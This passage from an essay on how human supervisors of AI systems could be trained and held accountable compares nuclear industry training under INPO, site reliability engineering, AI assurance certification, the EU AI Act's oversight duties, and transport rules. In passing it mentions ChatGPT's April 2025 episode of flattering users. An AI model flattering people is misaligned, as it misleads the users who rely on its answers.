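| Just-in-time | Unstable, but several strategies are still possible | Invent or combine responses as events unfold |
| Just-for-now | Unstable, with few options | Apply quick fixes and accept high risk |
| Just-this-way | Emergency, with options nearly gone | Impose one plan on everybody in the network |

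Late one night in April 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt as a just-for-now fix while it prepared to restore the older model. A course for AI supervisors could teach them to notice which mode they are working in, and to stop relying on quick fixes before they run out of them.

The research also places the start of a crisis before the outage that customers notice. For operators, it begins when they can no longer make sense of what the system is doing or are running out of things to try, which may be days earlier. By the time the service fails, they may already be regaining options. Managers who arrive at that point with a simple explanation and a firm plan can make matters worse. After the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, a director at the electricity company PG&E credited its fast recovery to supervisors who "just stayed the hell out of the way".

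Anthropic's trouble with its coding assistant in the spring of 2026 only partly fits this picture. The engineers had misread the service while it was running, which is a crisis in Schulman and Roe's terms. But experienced grid operators are supposed to notice when they are losing their understanding of the system, and Anthropic's engineers at first did not.

One reason for the difference may be that the physics of the grid doesn't change from year to year. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that people can trust their expert intuition only if their surroundings are regular enough to learn from and they get prolonged practice with good feedback. A remote assistant for driverless cars gets plenty of practice, but perhaps little feedback on answers that caused no harm. A chatbot engineer may see a given kind of fault only once, in a model that the company retires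 a few months later. Both could still learn habits that carry over, such as checking whether several small changes have combined to cause a fault, but they are less likely than a grid operator to develop a feel for the system.

The researchers are modest about how far their findings apply. *A control room metric* covers only infrastructure that has control rooms and a legal duty to be reliable, and most chatbots have neither. It also does not claim that a control room is enough to guarantee reliability. *Organizing for Reliability* questions the early studies because they examined parts of organisations rather than whole ones. A flight deck may be superbly run without making the rest of the navy any more reliable. All of this research describes people who are already good at their jobs. It does not show that an academy would prevent accidents by teaching their habits to newcomers.

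Still, Dietterich (2018) applied the idea to AI in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, arguing that in high-risk uses the people and the AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation. Gaube and colleagues give an example from air traffic control that would suit Roe's academy well. Their overseers are experienced controllers with added technical training. They keep testing the AI, compare notes with controllers in other sectors to find recurring errors, replay incidents, and decide in which situations to use the system. One control centre could usefully share most of this knowledge with others.

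Such sharing rarely happens without help. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) review lessons from earlier technological disasters that people who build and use AI have yet to learn. These lessons include tracing who is responsible for what, and treating the organisation around a machine as part of the engineering.

### The nuclear industry's academy

The nuclear industry has had something close to Roe's academy for decades. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. The Kemeny commission had urged the industry to set its own standards of excellence and to check them independently. The utilities also feared that another accident at any plant might turn the public against all of them. The title of the best-known study of INPO, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to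 this shared danger.

Early on, INPO worked on the problem that had let the warning from Davis-Besse get lost. Its staff review reports of unusual events at every plant, pick out the events that could have led to something worse, and send recommendations to all the utilities. When INPO teams later visit a plant, they check whether it has acted on the recommendations.

INPO relies mainly on its plant visits. About every two years, a team that includes people on loan from other utilities spends roughly two weeks at a plant. The team watches shifts and maintenance work, questions staff at every level, and discusses its findings with the company's chief executive. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the ratings, but the chief executives learn how the others have done at a yearly meeting. Rees thought the embarrassment of doing badly in front of equals was a large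 part of INPO's power, since each executive knew that the others regarded a badly run plant as a threat to their own. A poor rating can also cost a company money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers ratings when it sets premiums.

Peer pressure has limits, and Rees shows them in the case of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised its management for years without much result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then found the company's recovery plans inadequate and told its board so in exceptionally blunt terms, and the company's top executives soon left. The other utilities' disapproval worked in the end, but only once the regulator had closed the plant. Rees describes the NRC as INPO's "gorilla in the closet". (The sleeping operators held NRC licences,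 so neither system comes out of the episode especially well.)

In 1985 the industry brought its training under a National Academy for Nuclear Training. The academy is mostly a framework for utilities' own training centres, though INPO runs some courses and seminars. To have a programme accredited, a utility first reviews it and writes a frank report on its weaknesses. An INPO team then inspects the training, and the utility's managers go before the National Nuclear Accrediting Board. The board's members come from utilities, universities and other industries, and include people nominated by the NRC. The board can accredit the programme, put it on probation or withdraw its accreditation. Utilities must renew their accreditation every few years.

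The board requires the utility to analyse the job, derive learning objectives from the analysis, design the training around them, test whether trainees have mastered them, and revise the course according to how graduates perform at work. The last step would probably matter most for AI supervisors. A hospital that retrained its clinical safety officers each time they failed to notice that a model had drifted would at least base the training on its own mistakes.

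The NRC licenses the operators at the reactor controls, but INPO also accredits the training of maintenance, chemistry and radiation-protection technicians, who need no NRC licence. For these technicians, the nuclear industry has an academy without a licence, though the plants they work in need a federal licence to run.

### Whether it made plants safer

American reactors have run far better since INPO began. According to the US Energy Information Administration, they produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Automatic emergency shutdowns, which happen when a safety system detects a problem, fell from roughly seven a year at a typical reactor in 1980 to about one a year in 1990. Shutdowns are the better measure of safety, because reactors can produce more for reasons unrelated to it. Neither measure is much help in estimating the chance of a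 rare disaster.

The figures also don't isolate INPO's effect. Every American utility with a reactor joined, so there are no non-members to compare. Over the same years, the NRC demanded expensive equipment changes and overhauled operator licensing, and plant staff gained experience with machines that had been new in the 1970s. Reactor ownership later changed too. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulating electricity markets and concentrating reactors in fewer companies were associated with a 10% rise in operating efficiency, mostly from fewer and shorter outages. INPO very likely contributed, given how closely its teams looked at daily practice, but nobody can say how much.

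One of INPO's failures is easier to identify. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the same Ohio plant, discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to contain the pressure. Neither INPO's visiting teams nor the NRC's inspectors had caught the corrosion, which had gone on for years.

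### When an industry sets its own standards

The obvious objection to INPO is that the companies it inspects pay for it and write its standards. The Kemeny commission had wanted a stricter system for training, in which the regulator itself would accredit the institutions. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to issue regulations or "other appropriate" guidance on training plant staff, in the same law that led to the revised operators' licence.

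The NRC left most of the work to INPO. In March 1985 it published a policy statement that endorsed INPO's accreditation scheme and put off writing new training regulations for at least two years while the utilities got their programmes accredited. NRC staff would watch the process and judge the results. The arrangement had advantages because INPO already had people who knew what a good maintenance course looked like, and utilities were more willing to admit weaknesses to INPO than to an agency that could fine them.

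Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a policy statement did not meet Congress's requirement for binding rules. The NRC therefore adopted a training rule in 1993. It covers nine categories of staff, from electricians and chemistry technicians to shift supervisors, and requires plants to train them using the five-step method that INPO already used. The NRC still accepted INPO accreditation as a way to comply.

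The lawsuit therefore changed little about the training itself, but a utility that let its training deteriorate would now be breaking federal law as well as annoying other utilities. An AI academy could develop in the same order, with practitioners working out the method and a regulator making it compulsory once it had been tried. The danger is that the regulator never acts. In the nuclear industry, making training compulsory took an act of Congress, a lawsuit and 14 years from the accident.

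The public also sees very little of INPO's work. Another group associated with Public Citizen tried to obtain INPO's reports on plant events from the NRC, and in 1992 the same appeals court ruled that the agency could keep them confidential because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. Secrecy probably makes the reports more candid. It also means that people who live near a plant have to trust the industry's word that the system works, and many critics of AI companies refuse to trust those companies in that way.

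An AI version would lack some of the conditions that held INPO together. In 1979 the members were a few dozen utilities, most of them monopolies in their own territory, so a utility lost no customers by helping another with its training. AI companies compete fiercely, and many thousands of organisations use their systems. It is also less obvious that an accident at one company would harm the others. In October 2023 a driverless car from the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, later gave up on robotaxis. Waymo went on expanding in the same city, though a worse accident might well bring down the whole industry.

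### A field that spread through books and conferences

Rival software companies have developed a shared practice, site reliability engineering (SRE), without an institute to make them do it. SRE means treating the running of large online services as an engineering problem. Ewerlof's *AI Reliability Engineering* traces the term to Ben Treynor Sloss of Google in 2003. Many of the engineers who get up at night to repair a chatbot belong to this tradition.

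Its central idea is a target for how reliable a service must be. A service that must work 99.9% of the time may fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, which engineers call its error budget. Developers can keep releasing new features while some of the budget remains. Once it is used up, the team stops risky releases and works on reliability until the service meets its target again. Because the rule is set in advance, an engineer on shift does not need a licence, or to win an argument with a manager, to stop a risky release.

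After a serious failure, the team writes a review of what happened and what to change, without blaming individuals, so that people will tell the truth. Newcomers learn partly by shadowing experienced colleagues on call and by acting out old incidents, with one person playing the failing system. Google staff described these methods in the book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), which is free to read online. The USENIX association runs conferences where people from competing firms share their experience. Engineers can buy certificates in related skills, but no one needs a credential to do the work.

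Laura Nolan's career illustrates how the field renews itself. Nolan contributed to the Google book and several later ones, sits on the USENIX board, and volunteers at its conferences. In *Responsible Use of ML in SRE Work*, Nolan and Murphy discuss which operations tasks engineers can hand to AI tools and which they should keep. AI companies also take part. In the conference talk *SRE for AI and AI for SRE*, Underwood (2025) described the difficulties of running very large AI systems at Anthropic and where human expertise is still essential when models help with the work.

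Outsiders can also learn from published incident reviews. In *Quick thoughts on GitHub Actions Aug 26 incident*, a practitioner relates one company's outage to others. He or she attributes most major software failures to systems running out of capacity, faults in routing traffic, or security measures that lock out legitimate users, as when a certificate expires, and expects these problems to cause incidents for as long as software exists. This analysis is very close to the study of precursors that Roe wanted, and it didn't require anyone to pay a membership fee.

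But companies choose whether to publish reviews and what to leave out of them. OpenAI and Anthropic explained their faults in some detail but didn't identify who had the authority to reverse a change. INPO's reports are fuller, but outsiders can't read them. An academy for AI supervisors might need both a confidential channel for near misses and a public account of anything that harmed people.

SRE's effect on reliability is also hard to isolate, because the companies that adopted it were spending heavily on better equipment at the same time. Nor does SRE guarantee good results. *Life comes at you fast*, a post on the same blog as the GitHub analysis, notes after one outage at Anthropic that Claude Code had been available less than 99% of the time over the previous 60 days. That is more than 14 hours of trouble, though the author admits that such percentages are a crude measure.

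The greater difficulty is that SRE grew up around things a computer can count, such as failed requests and slow pages. ChatGPT was up and answering promptly during OpenAI's flattery episode. An article in ACM Queue explains that ordinary alarms are of limited use here because even slowness is hard to define for a model, and checking in real time whether answers are correct is almost impossible. A long document or a difficult mathematical question should take longer. To set an error budget for flattery, somebody would have to decide what counts as flattery and measure it in millions of conversations.

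The informal system also passes on knowledge unevenly. When Ewerlof began working with AI in 2022 and asked experienced colleagues for help, their advice was out of date, so Ewerlof learned by experiment instead. Underwood, who co-wrote a book on reliable machine learning, said on a Google podcast that the field moves too fast for books and that current practice belongs in blogs and articles. Another episode, *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, claims that AI agents mean the job itself has to change "right now". Engineers at a large AI company can keep up by talking to colleagues, but a hospital's clinical safety officer probably cannot, so an academy would help the officer more.

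### Who is organising a profession in AI

The most active efforts to professionalize are in AI assurance, which involves checking AI systems and reporting on whether they deserve trust. Assurance staff, such as auditors and model testers, are not AI supervisors, because they usually examine a system at intervals and do not run it. But their debate about professional standards is a few years further along.

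Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and experts between November 2024 and February 2025 for *Going pro?*, a paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Interviewees agreed that the work requires technical knowledge, an understanding of law and policy, and experience of managing risk. They doubted that one person could have all three in depth and preferred teams. But Groves and colleagues found no coherent set of activities that everyone would call AI assurance, and several interviewees disagreed about what "audit" means.

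Nearly all of them thought certification would help in some way, such as by reassuring clients or giving newcomers a route into the field. They also saw risks. Clients may be unable to tell a demanding certificate from one that merely looks good. Experienced people may not bother to get certified, which would make a certificate a sign of inexperience. Somebody with a general certificate might feel qualified to judge a medical or financial system and approve a dangerous one. Groves and colleagues therefore call certification no "silver bullet" and recommend separate tracks for different skills, which people could add to over a career.

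A common standard can be weak even when everybody follows it. Interviewees complained that ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, often requires only that a company have a process. One said a company could meet some of its criteria by doing almost nothing or by doing an enormous amount. To avoid this problem, INPO sends people to watch the work for two weeks, which is expensive.

Many interviewees said their own organisation should issue certificates. The sample is small, and Groves and colleagues acknowledge that the interviewees have interests of their own. Most interviewees wanted a government or a national accreditation body to back any scheme, partly to prevent capture by firms with other priorities.

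Organisations that sell training or credentials have a financial interest in recommending them. BABL AI and ForHumanity train and certify AI auditors under their own programmes. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors offers training and a code of conduct. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which built a large business certifying privacy staff, now sells a course and an examination in AI governance. BCS, the British professional body for computing, argued in 2024 that everyone in a high-stakes AI role should be a registered professional who meets independent standards. BCS charges for membership and awards chartered status. Their advice isn't wrong for that reason, and the people who know most about training tend to be the people who provide it, as was true of INPO. But INPO's founders stood to lose their plants if the training was poor, while a body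 that sells certificates earns its fee either way. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology have no certificate to sell, which makes their lukewarm verdict more persuasive.

The British government has chosen a gradual approach. In September 2025 its technology department published a plan for independent AI assurance that did not include a compulsory licence. The department promised to bring together interested organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, as groundwork for a possible later scheme to certify or register professionals. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

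An academy for AI supervisors could adopt some of this material, especially on law and risk, but it would have to develop the practical part itself. The IAPP's AI governance exam, for instance, is multiple choice. It can show that candidates know what human oversight is supposed to achieve, but not whether they, working alone on a night shift, would notice that a model had begun to go wrong.

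## The case for holding the employer responsible

Even a well-trained supervisor has to work with whatever the employer provides. The employer decides how many people are on shift, how long the shift lasts, what appears on their screens and who may switch the system off. Waymo, for example, decides how many remote agents to keep on duty for its fleet, and an agent cannot change that number by passing an examination. Supporters of the third position conclude that the legal duty should fall on the employer.

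Accident law has long used similar reasoning. In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. When supervision fails, that party is usually the employer, because it can add a second person to the night shift or replace a confusing alarm. The employer can also pay compensation, which an hourly worker usually can't.

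Fairness is another reason to hold the employer responsible. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a worker who absorbs the blame for a machine's failure, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a report from the European Union's data protection supervisor, takes up the idea and warns organisations against using overseers this way. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the woman in the driver's seat but not the company. A personal licence could make this worse by giving the regulator someone easy to punish.

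British workplace safety law has relied mainly on employers since 1974. The Health and Safety at Work Act requires them to protect staff and the public as far as is reasonably practicable, including by training and supervising people properly. It mostly lets employers choose how to do this. Accidents killed 651 employees in 1974 and have killed fewer than 150 workers a year recently. Much of the fall came from the decline of mining and heavy industry, so the figures are weak evidence that the law worked.

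### What the AI Act requires of providers

The European Union's AI Act takes the same approach. It gives one set of oversight duties to the provider and another to the deployer, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help diagnose patients. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines confirm that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk.

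Article 14 sets out the provider's duties. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints it in full. The article's first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under the second, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under the third, oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build these measures into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

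The fourth paragraph describes the overseer's side of the job. The system must reach the deployer in a state that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong
- interpret its output correctly
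- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

A fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities.

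The article uses these abilities as design requirements, though they would also make a reasonable course outline. A provider can comply by supplying readable outputs, a good manual and a working stop button, even if the person on shift later ignores all three. The item on automation bias is especially undemanding, because someone can be fully aware that they tend to trust the machine too much and still do it.

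### What the AI Act requires of deployers

The employer's main duty is in the second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A licence could certify a supervisor's competence and training, but only the organisation can provide the authority and support. The strongest point in favour of the European approach is that one provision covers both the supervisor's skill and the conditions in which the supervisor uses it.

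The third paragraph of Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources. The fifth requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator) without undue delay. The sixth requires the deployer to keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Fines under the Act for breaking the article can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

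In the hospital that Gaube and colleagues describe, the clinical safety officer spots the failing tool but other people restrict it, and it is unclear whether this satisfies the second paragraph. On a strict reading, the officer needs the authority to stop the tool, having been given oversight of it. A looser reading would require only the authority to get a quick answer from someone who can stop it. The third paragraph seems to favour the looser reading, but no court has ruled on the question because the duty does not apply yet.

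Of the three supervisors introduced earlier, these articles would clearly cover only the hospital officer. The Act leaves motor vehicles mostly to their own safety laws, so Articles 14 and 26 would not apply directly to a driverless taxi. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because millions of people use it, so Article 26 does not cover the engineer who rolls one back unless somebody has adapted the chatbot to a high-risk task such as sifting job applications.

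### What changed in 2026

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a week earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

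The wording of Articles 14 and 26 is unchanged, but systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same model. A private clinic could therefore buy a scan-reading tool in 2027 and use it for years with no duty under Article 26 to appoint a competent overseer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. The Commission may also limit Article 14 for certain products, including medical devices, where other EU safety law gives at least equal protection.

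Article 4, on AI literacy, did change. It has applied since February 2025 to every provider and deployer, whatever the risk of the system. It originally required them to ensure, as best they could, sufficient AI literacy among staff who work with AI. The official text now requires only "measures to support the development of AI literacy" and states that employers need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. Employers must still consider their staff's experience and training, where the system will be used, and whom it will affect.

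According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had proposed going further by removing employers' direct duty altogether and only having governments encourage literacy. Parliament insisted on keeping the duty in a softer form. According to the recital (the part of a law that gives its reasons), the stricter version did not suit every organisation and burdened small ones in particular.

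The duty in Article 26 is now the more important of the two for supervisors, because a deployer breaches it by assigning oversight to an incompetent person, even if that person has attended many courses.

### No syllabus, examination or register

These articles do not specify what a hospital's safety officer should know. The Act does not prescribe a syllabus or an examination, and it sets up a database of high-risk systems but not of the people who oversee them. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator, confirms that Article 4 does not require standard training, outside certificates or an "AI officer". The regulator nevertheless advises companies to keep records of their training, because a lack of literacy may count as a breach of their duty of care if someone is harmed. Fear of a lawsuit may therefore partly replace the pressure to train staff that was lost when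 the article was softened.

The technical standard in preparation is unlikely to fill the gap, because it deals mainly with products. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, has clauses on how quickly an overseer must react, on overload, on testing for automation bias and on training material. The only clause with "competency" in its title concerns people who check biometric matches. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a summary of the same draft, describes it as intended primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. DIN announced that the public could comment on the draft until October 2026, so the final version may differ.

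Official guidance is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), issued in May, cover which systems are high-risk and leave the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, published recommendations in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) while the European standards were pending. A draft European competence standard already exists for a neighbouring occupation, SIST's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), although EU law does not require companies to employ an AI ethicist.

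*An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, suggests how employers could proceed in the meantime. It sorts staff into three tiers by what they do with AI, whatever their job title. Everyone in the organisation would need basic awareness, and people who use AI in their work would need to know how their particular tools fail. Those in the top tier, who operate or oversee high-risk systems, would have to recognise malfunction, drift and bias, and know when to override. The employer would document an assessment of their competence at least once a year or whenever the system changed.

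In its brief, Interface advises against a certificate until there is a validated test, since a certificate based on an untested exam could become a formality. A 2024 review cited in the brief found that existing tests of AI literacy were designed for students and the general public, and that few had been checked beyond basic validity. Waiting is sensible, but it leaves each employer to devise its own yearly assessment in the meantime.

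### Checklists and performance tests

Holding employers responsible for competent oversight requires a way to tell whether they provide it. Langer and colleagues compare two methods, the simpler of which is a checklist. An auditor would ask whether anyone has told the overseer about automation bias, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. Checklists are cheap and familiar, but a company could pass one while its overseers missed most of the errors.

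IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams asked for proof of human oversight point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that its choice was the best available.

The alternative is to test performance. Overseers would monitor the system for a set period while testers recorded whether they noticed faulty outputs, stepped in when necessary and corrected only the outputs that needed it. The last measure is essential because someone who overrides every output will catch every error but make the system useless.

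Performance tests are expensive, partly because they need a lot of errors. If a radiologist catches 80% of a tool's mistakes on average, chance alone could put the score on a test with 20 mistakes anywhere from about 13 to 19. That would make the radiologist hard to distinguish from a colleague who catches 65% or 90%. With 200 mistakes, the score would usually fall between 149 and 171, or roughly 75% to 85%. A tool that is wrong once in 100 scans would take 20,000 scans to make that many mistakes.

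Testers can get around this by planting errors. Airports already do this with luggage screeners. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, records whether the screener reacts, and then reveals that the weapon was fake. A hospital could do the same with old scans, as long as no planted error ever reached a patient's record. The safety officer studies trends, so testers could replay a year of dashboard data in which the tool begins to deteriorate on a known date, and count the weeks until the officer raises the alarm.

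Other problems are harder to solve. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so testers can't always say which outputs were wrong. Results from one setting may not carry over to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat a test when the software and staff keep changing. Designing a good test takes people trained in psychology or in how humans use computers, and a small clinic is unlikely to employ any.

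Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, with a performance test whenever a checklist result is unclear. But a checklist result can be clear and still be wrong. It would be safer to require a performance test before an overseer starts work, after a major update and after any serious incident. Providers could supply the test material, since they know what has changed in the system, so that each clinic doesn't have to create its own. An outside body would still need to check the material, because a provider has little reason to include the errors that embarrass it most.

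### Rules for driverless cars and drones

Before the AI Act's oversight duties took effect, transport regulators had already had to decide who may supervise automated machines. They all place requirements on the company, though they disagree about how much to require of the individual supervisor.

| Rules | What the individual needs | What the company needs | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, technical supervisors | Technical qualification, driving licence, training | Approval for the vehicle and its operating area | Detailed rules since 2022 |
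| California, driverless testing | Driving licence, company course | Testing permit | Since 2018, with a revision begun in 2025 |
| Britain, driverless services | Nothing set by the Act itself | Operator's licence | Act passed in 2024, full scheme planned for late 2027 |
| United States, small drones (Part 107) | Federal remote pilot certificate | Waiver to fly beyond sight | Since 2016 |
| United States, drones beyond sight (Part 108) | Company training, security check | Permit or certificate | Proposed in August 2025 |

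Germany has the strictest requirements for individual supervisors. A 2021 law lets vehicles drive themselves in approved areas if a technical supervisor is available, though the supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously. A vehicle that cannot continue stops safely and proposes a manoeuvre, which the supervisor can approve. The supervisor must also be able to deactivate the vehicle, and must contact any passengers once it has stopped. A 2022 ordinance requires supervisors to have an engineering degree or a state technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering.

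This is still not a licence like the reactor operator's, because no state examiner tests the supervisor on the job itself. The law also makes the vehicle's keeper, normally the company that runs the service, responsible for seeing that someone performs the supervisor's duties. An engineering degree would help with a failing sensor, but it is hard to see how it would help anyone recognise a school bus on a poor video feed. The rule has been little tested in practice because, as the German government has acknowledged, technical obstacles have kept companies from doing many of the things the law allows. Since December 2025 a separate ordinance has also allowed people in Germany to drive vehicles remotely, partly so that a human can take over when an autonomous vehicle reaches the edge of its operating area.

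California relies on companies to vouch for their own remote operators. To test a car with nobody inside, a company must certify to the Department of Motor Vehicles that its remote operators hold the right class of driving licence and have completed a training course that the company itself writes. In 2025 the department began revising its rules to treat remote driving and remote assistance separately. The distinction matters because Tesla's remote staff can steer its cars, while Waymo's cannot.

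Britain's Automated Vehicles Act licenses the organisation that operates a service with nobody in charge on board. The operator will have a general responsibility to detect and respond to problems during a journey. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, expected operators to show how they would train staff, keep them alert and give them breaks. In the meantime, the government planned to let pilot services run from 2026 under a separate permit.

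American drone rules may be shifting responsibility from the pilot to the company. Under Part 107, the pilot in command of a small commercial drone must pass a federal knowledge test, and flights beyond the pilot's sight need a waiver. The Federal Aviation Administration's proposed Part 108 would let approved companies make such flights routinely. Each company would appoint an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety and flight coordinators to oversee the aircraft, and neither would need a pilot's certificate. Because the drones covered by the proposal largely fly themselves and have simple controls, piloting skill matters less and the company's procedures and maintenance matter more.

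The same reasoning could apply to much AI supervision, but transport companies, unlike most users of AI, need permission before they start. The regulator can also withdraw that permission, as California did with Cruise. Under the AI Act, a bank can begin using a high-risk credit-scoring system without anyone's permission, and a regulator may not examine how the bank supervises it until something has gone wrong. Leaving staff qualifications to the employer is riskier without that first check.

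### A supervisor who depends on the employer

The employer that gives a supervisor tools and authority also pays the supervisor's wages. When a hospital's safety officer suspends a useful tool, the hospital loses money, even if the suspension turns out to be justified. The European Data Protection Supervisor's list of flawed assumptions about human oversight includes the belief that overseers have the authority to decide.

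In the opinion article *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) argues that the Act requires a person who can override the system, while the systems themselves penalise that person. McClune writes that some companies laid off senior staff to pay for AI, then brought them back as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. It is hard to know how common this is, but a contractor whose agreement is up for renewal in a month is in a weak position to shut anything down.

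An officer who supervises an AI system can cite the word "authority" in Article 26 of the EU AI Act. The Act also extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it. That would help an officer who told a regulator about a broken monitoring dashboard, but it is less clear that it would help one who stopped a tool for a day over a suspicion that proved wrong.

European data protection law shows what stronger protection could look like. Many organisations that handle personal data must appoint a data protection officer, who needs expert knowledge but no licence. The organisation may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it, and the officer reports to top management. Similar protection for AI supervisors would address much of Sharma's concern about engineers who cannot refuse an order, without requiring an examination. It would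 suit a hospital's single safety officer better than a remote-assistance centre, where dozens of agents on a shift can't all report to the board.

### Making senior managers answer

Some financial regulators would look first to people higher up in the organisation. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. The law can put pressure on whoever controls the budget when the person supervising the system has little power.

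Britain's rules for senior managers in finance offer a working model. Since 2016, the country's largest financial firms have had to get a regulator's approval for each senior manager and give the regulator a statement of what that manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Under a similar rule for AI, an executive would be personally responsible for how many supervisors were on shift and whether they could stop the system, and so would have a reason to listen when a supervisor asked for a second person at night.

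In April 2018, for example, the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new system, and many customers had trouble using their accounts, some for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022. The following April they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed its main supplier properly. The regime let regulators identify one responsible person, which no one outside OpenAI can do for the ChatGPT update of April 2025. But the process took five years, and his fine was small relative to bank executives' pay.

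The British regime also requires employers to certify each year that junior staff who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs. These staff include people who approve trading algorithms or monitor whether the algorithms are used in compliance with the rules, which are some of the closest existing jobs to supervising AI. A firm that hires such a person must ask previous employers for references covering six years, including any disciplinary action over conduct. Under a similar rule for driverless cars, a company hiring an agent whom Waymo had decertified would learn of the decertification. In 2025 the Treasury proposed taking the certification scheme out of statute so that regulators could replace it with a less burdensome one.

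American securities firms face a stricter rule. Since 2017, people at brokerage firms who are primarily responsible for designing trading algorithms, or who supervise that work day to day, have had to register as securities traders, which involves passing an examination. Regulators can therefore hold managers accountable and also require individuals to be qualified, but those overseeing much the same technology disagree about whether both are needed.

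The arrangement works best in large organisations with clear lines of command. In a clinic with a dozen staff, the accountable manager and the AI supervisor may be the same person. It also depends on evidence of what supervisors asked for and how managers responded. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs that the AI system generates, but these would not normally show that a supervisor had asked to suspend the tool and waited three days for an answer. Requiring companies to record every request to stop or restrict a system, along with the answer and the name of the person who gave it, would cost little and make it much harder for a manager to claim later that nobody had raised a concern.

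## The case against credentials: capture, scarcity and outdated syllabuses

The law can hold an employer responsible for poor supervision without requiring its staff to be certified, and people who take the fourth position think it should go no further. They expect a credential to protect established firms, make supervisors scarce and keep a syllabus in use after it is out of date. These objections are hard to answer together, because a remedy for one often makes another worse.

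### Who writes the entry rules

Capture happens when a regulated group controls the body that writes its rules and uses it for its own benefit. The economist George Stigler gave the standard account in 1971. A rule that keeps newcomers out of an occupation is worth a lot to each person already in it, so they will pay lobbyists, attend hearings and volunteer for the board. The same rule costs each customer very little, so few customers will fight it. Practitioners also know the work best, so legislators who want competent rules turn to them. Existing practitioners often get the new licence automatically, so they can vote to require an examination without having to sit it themselves.

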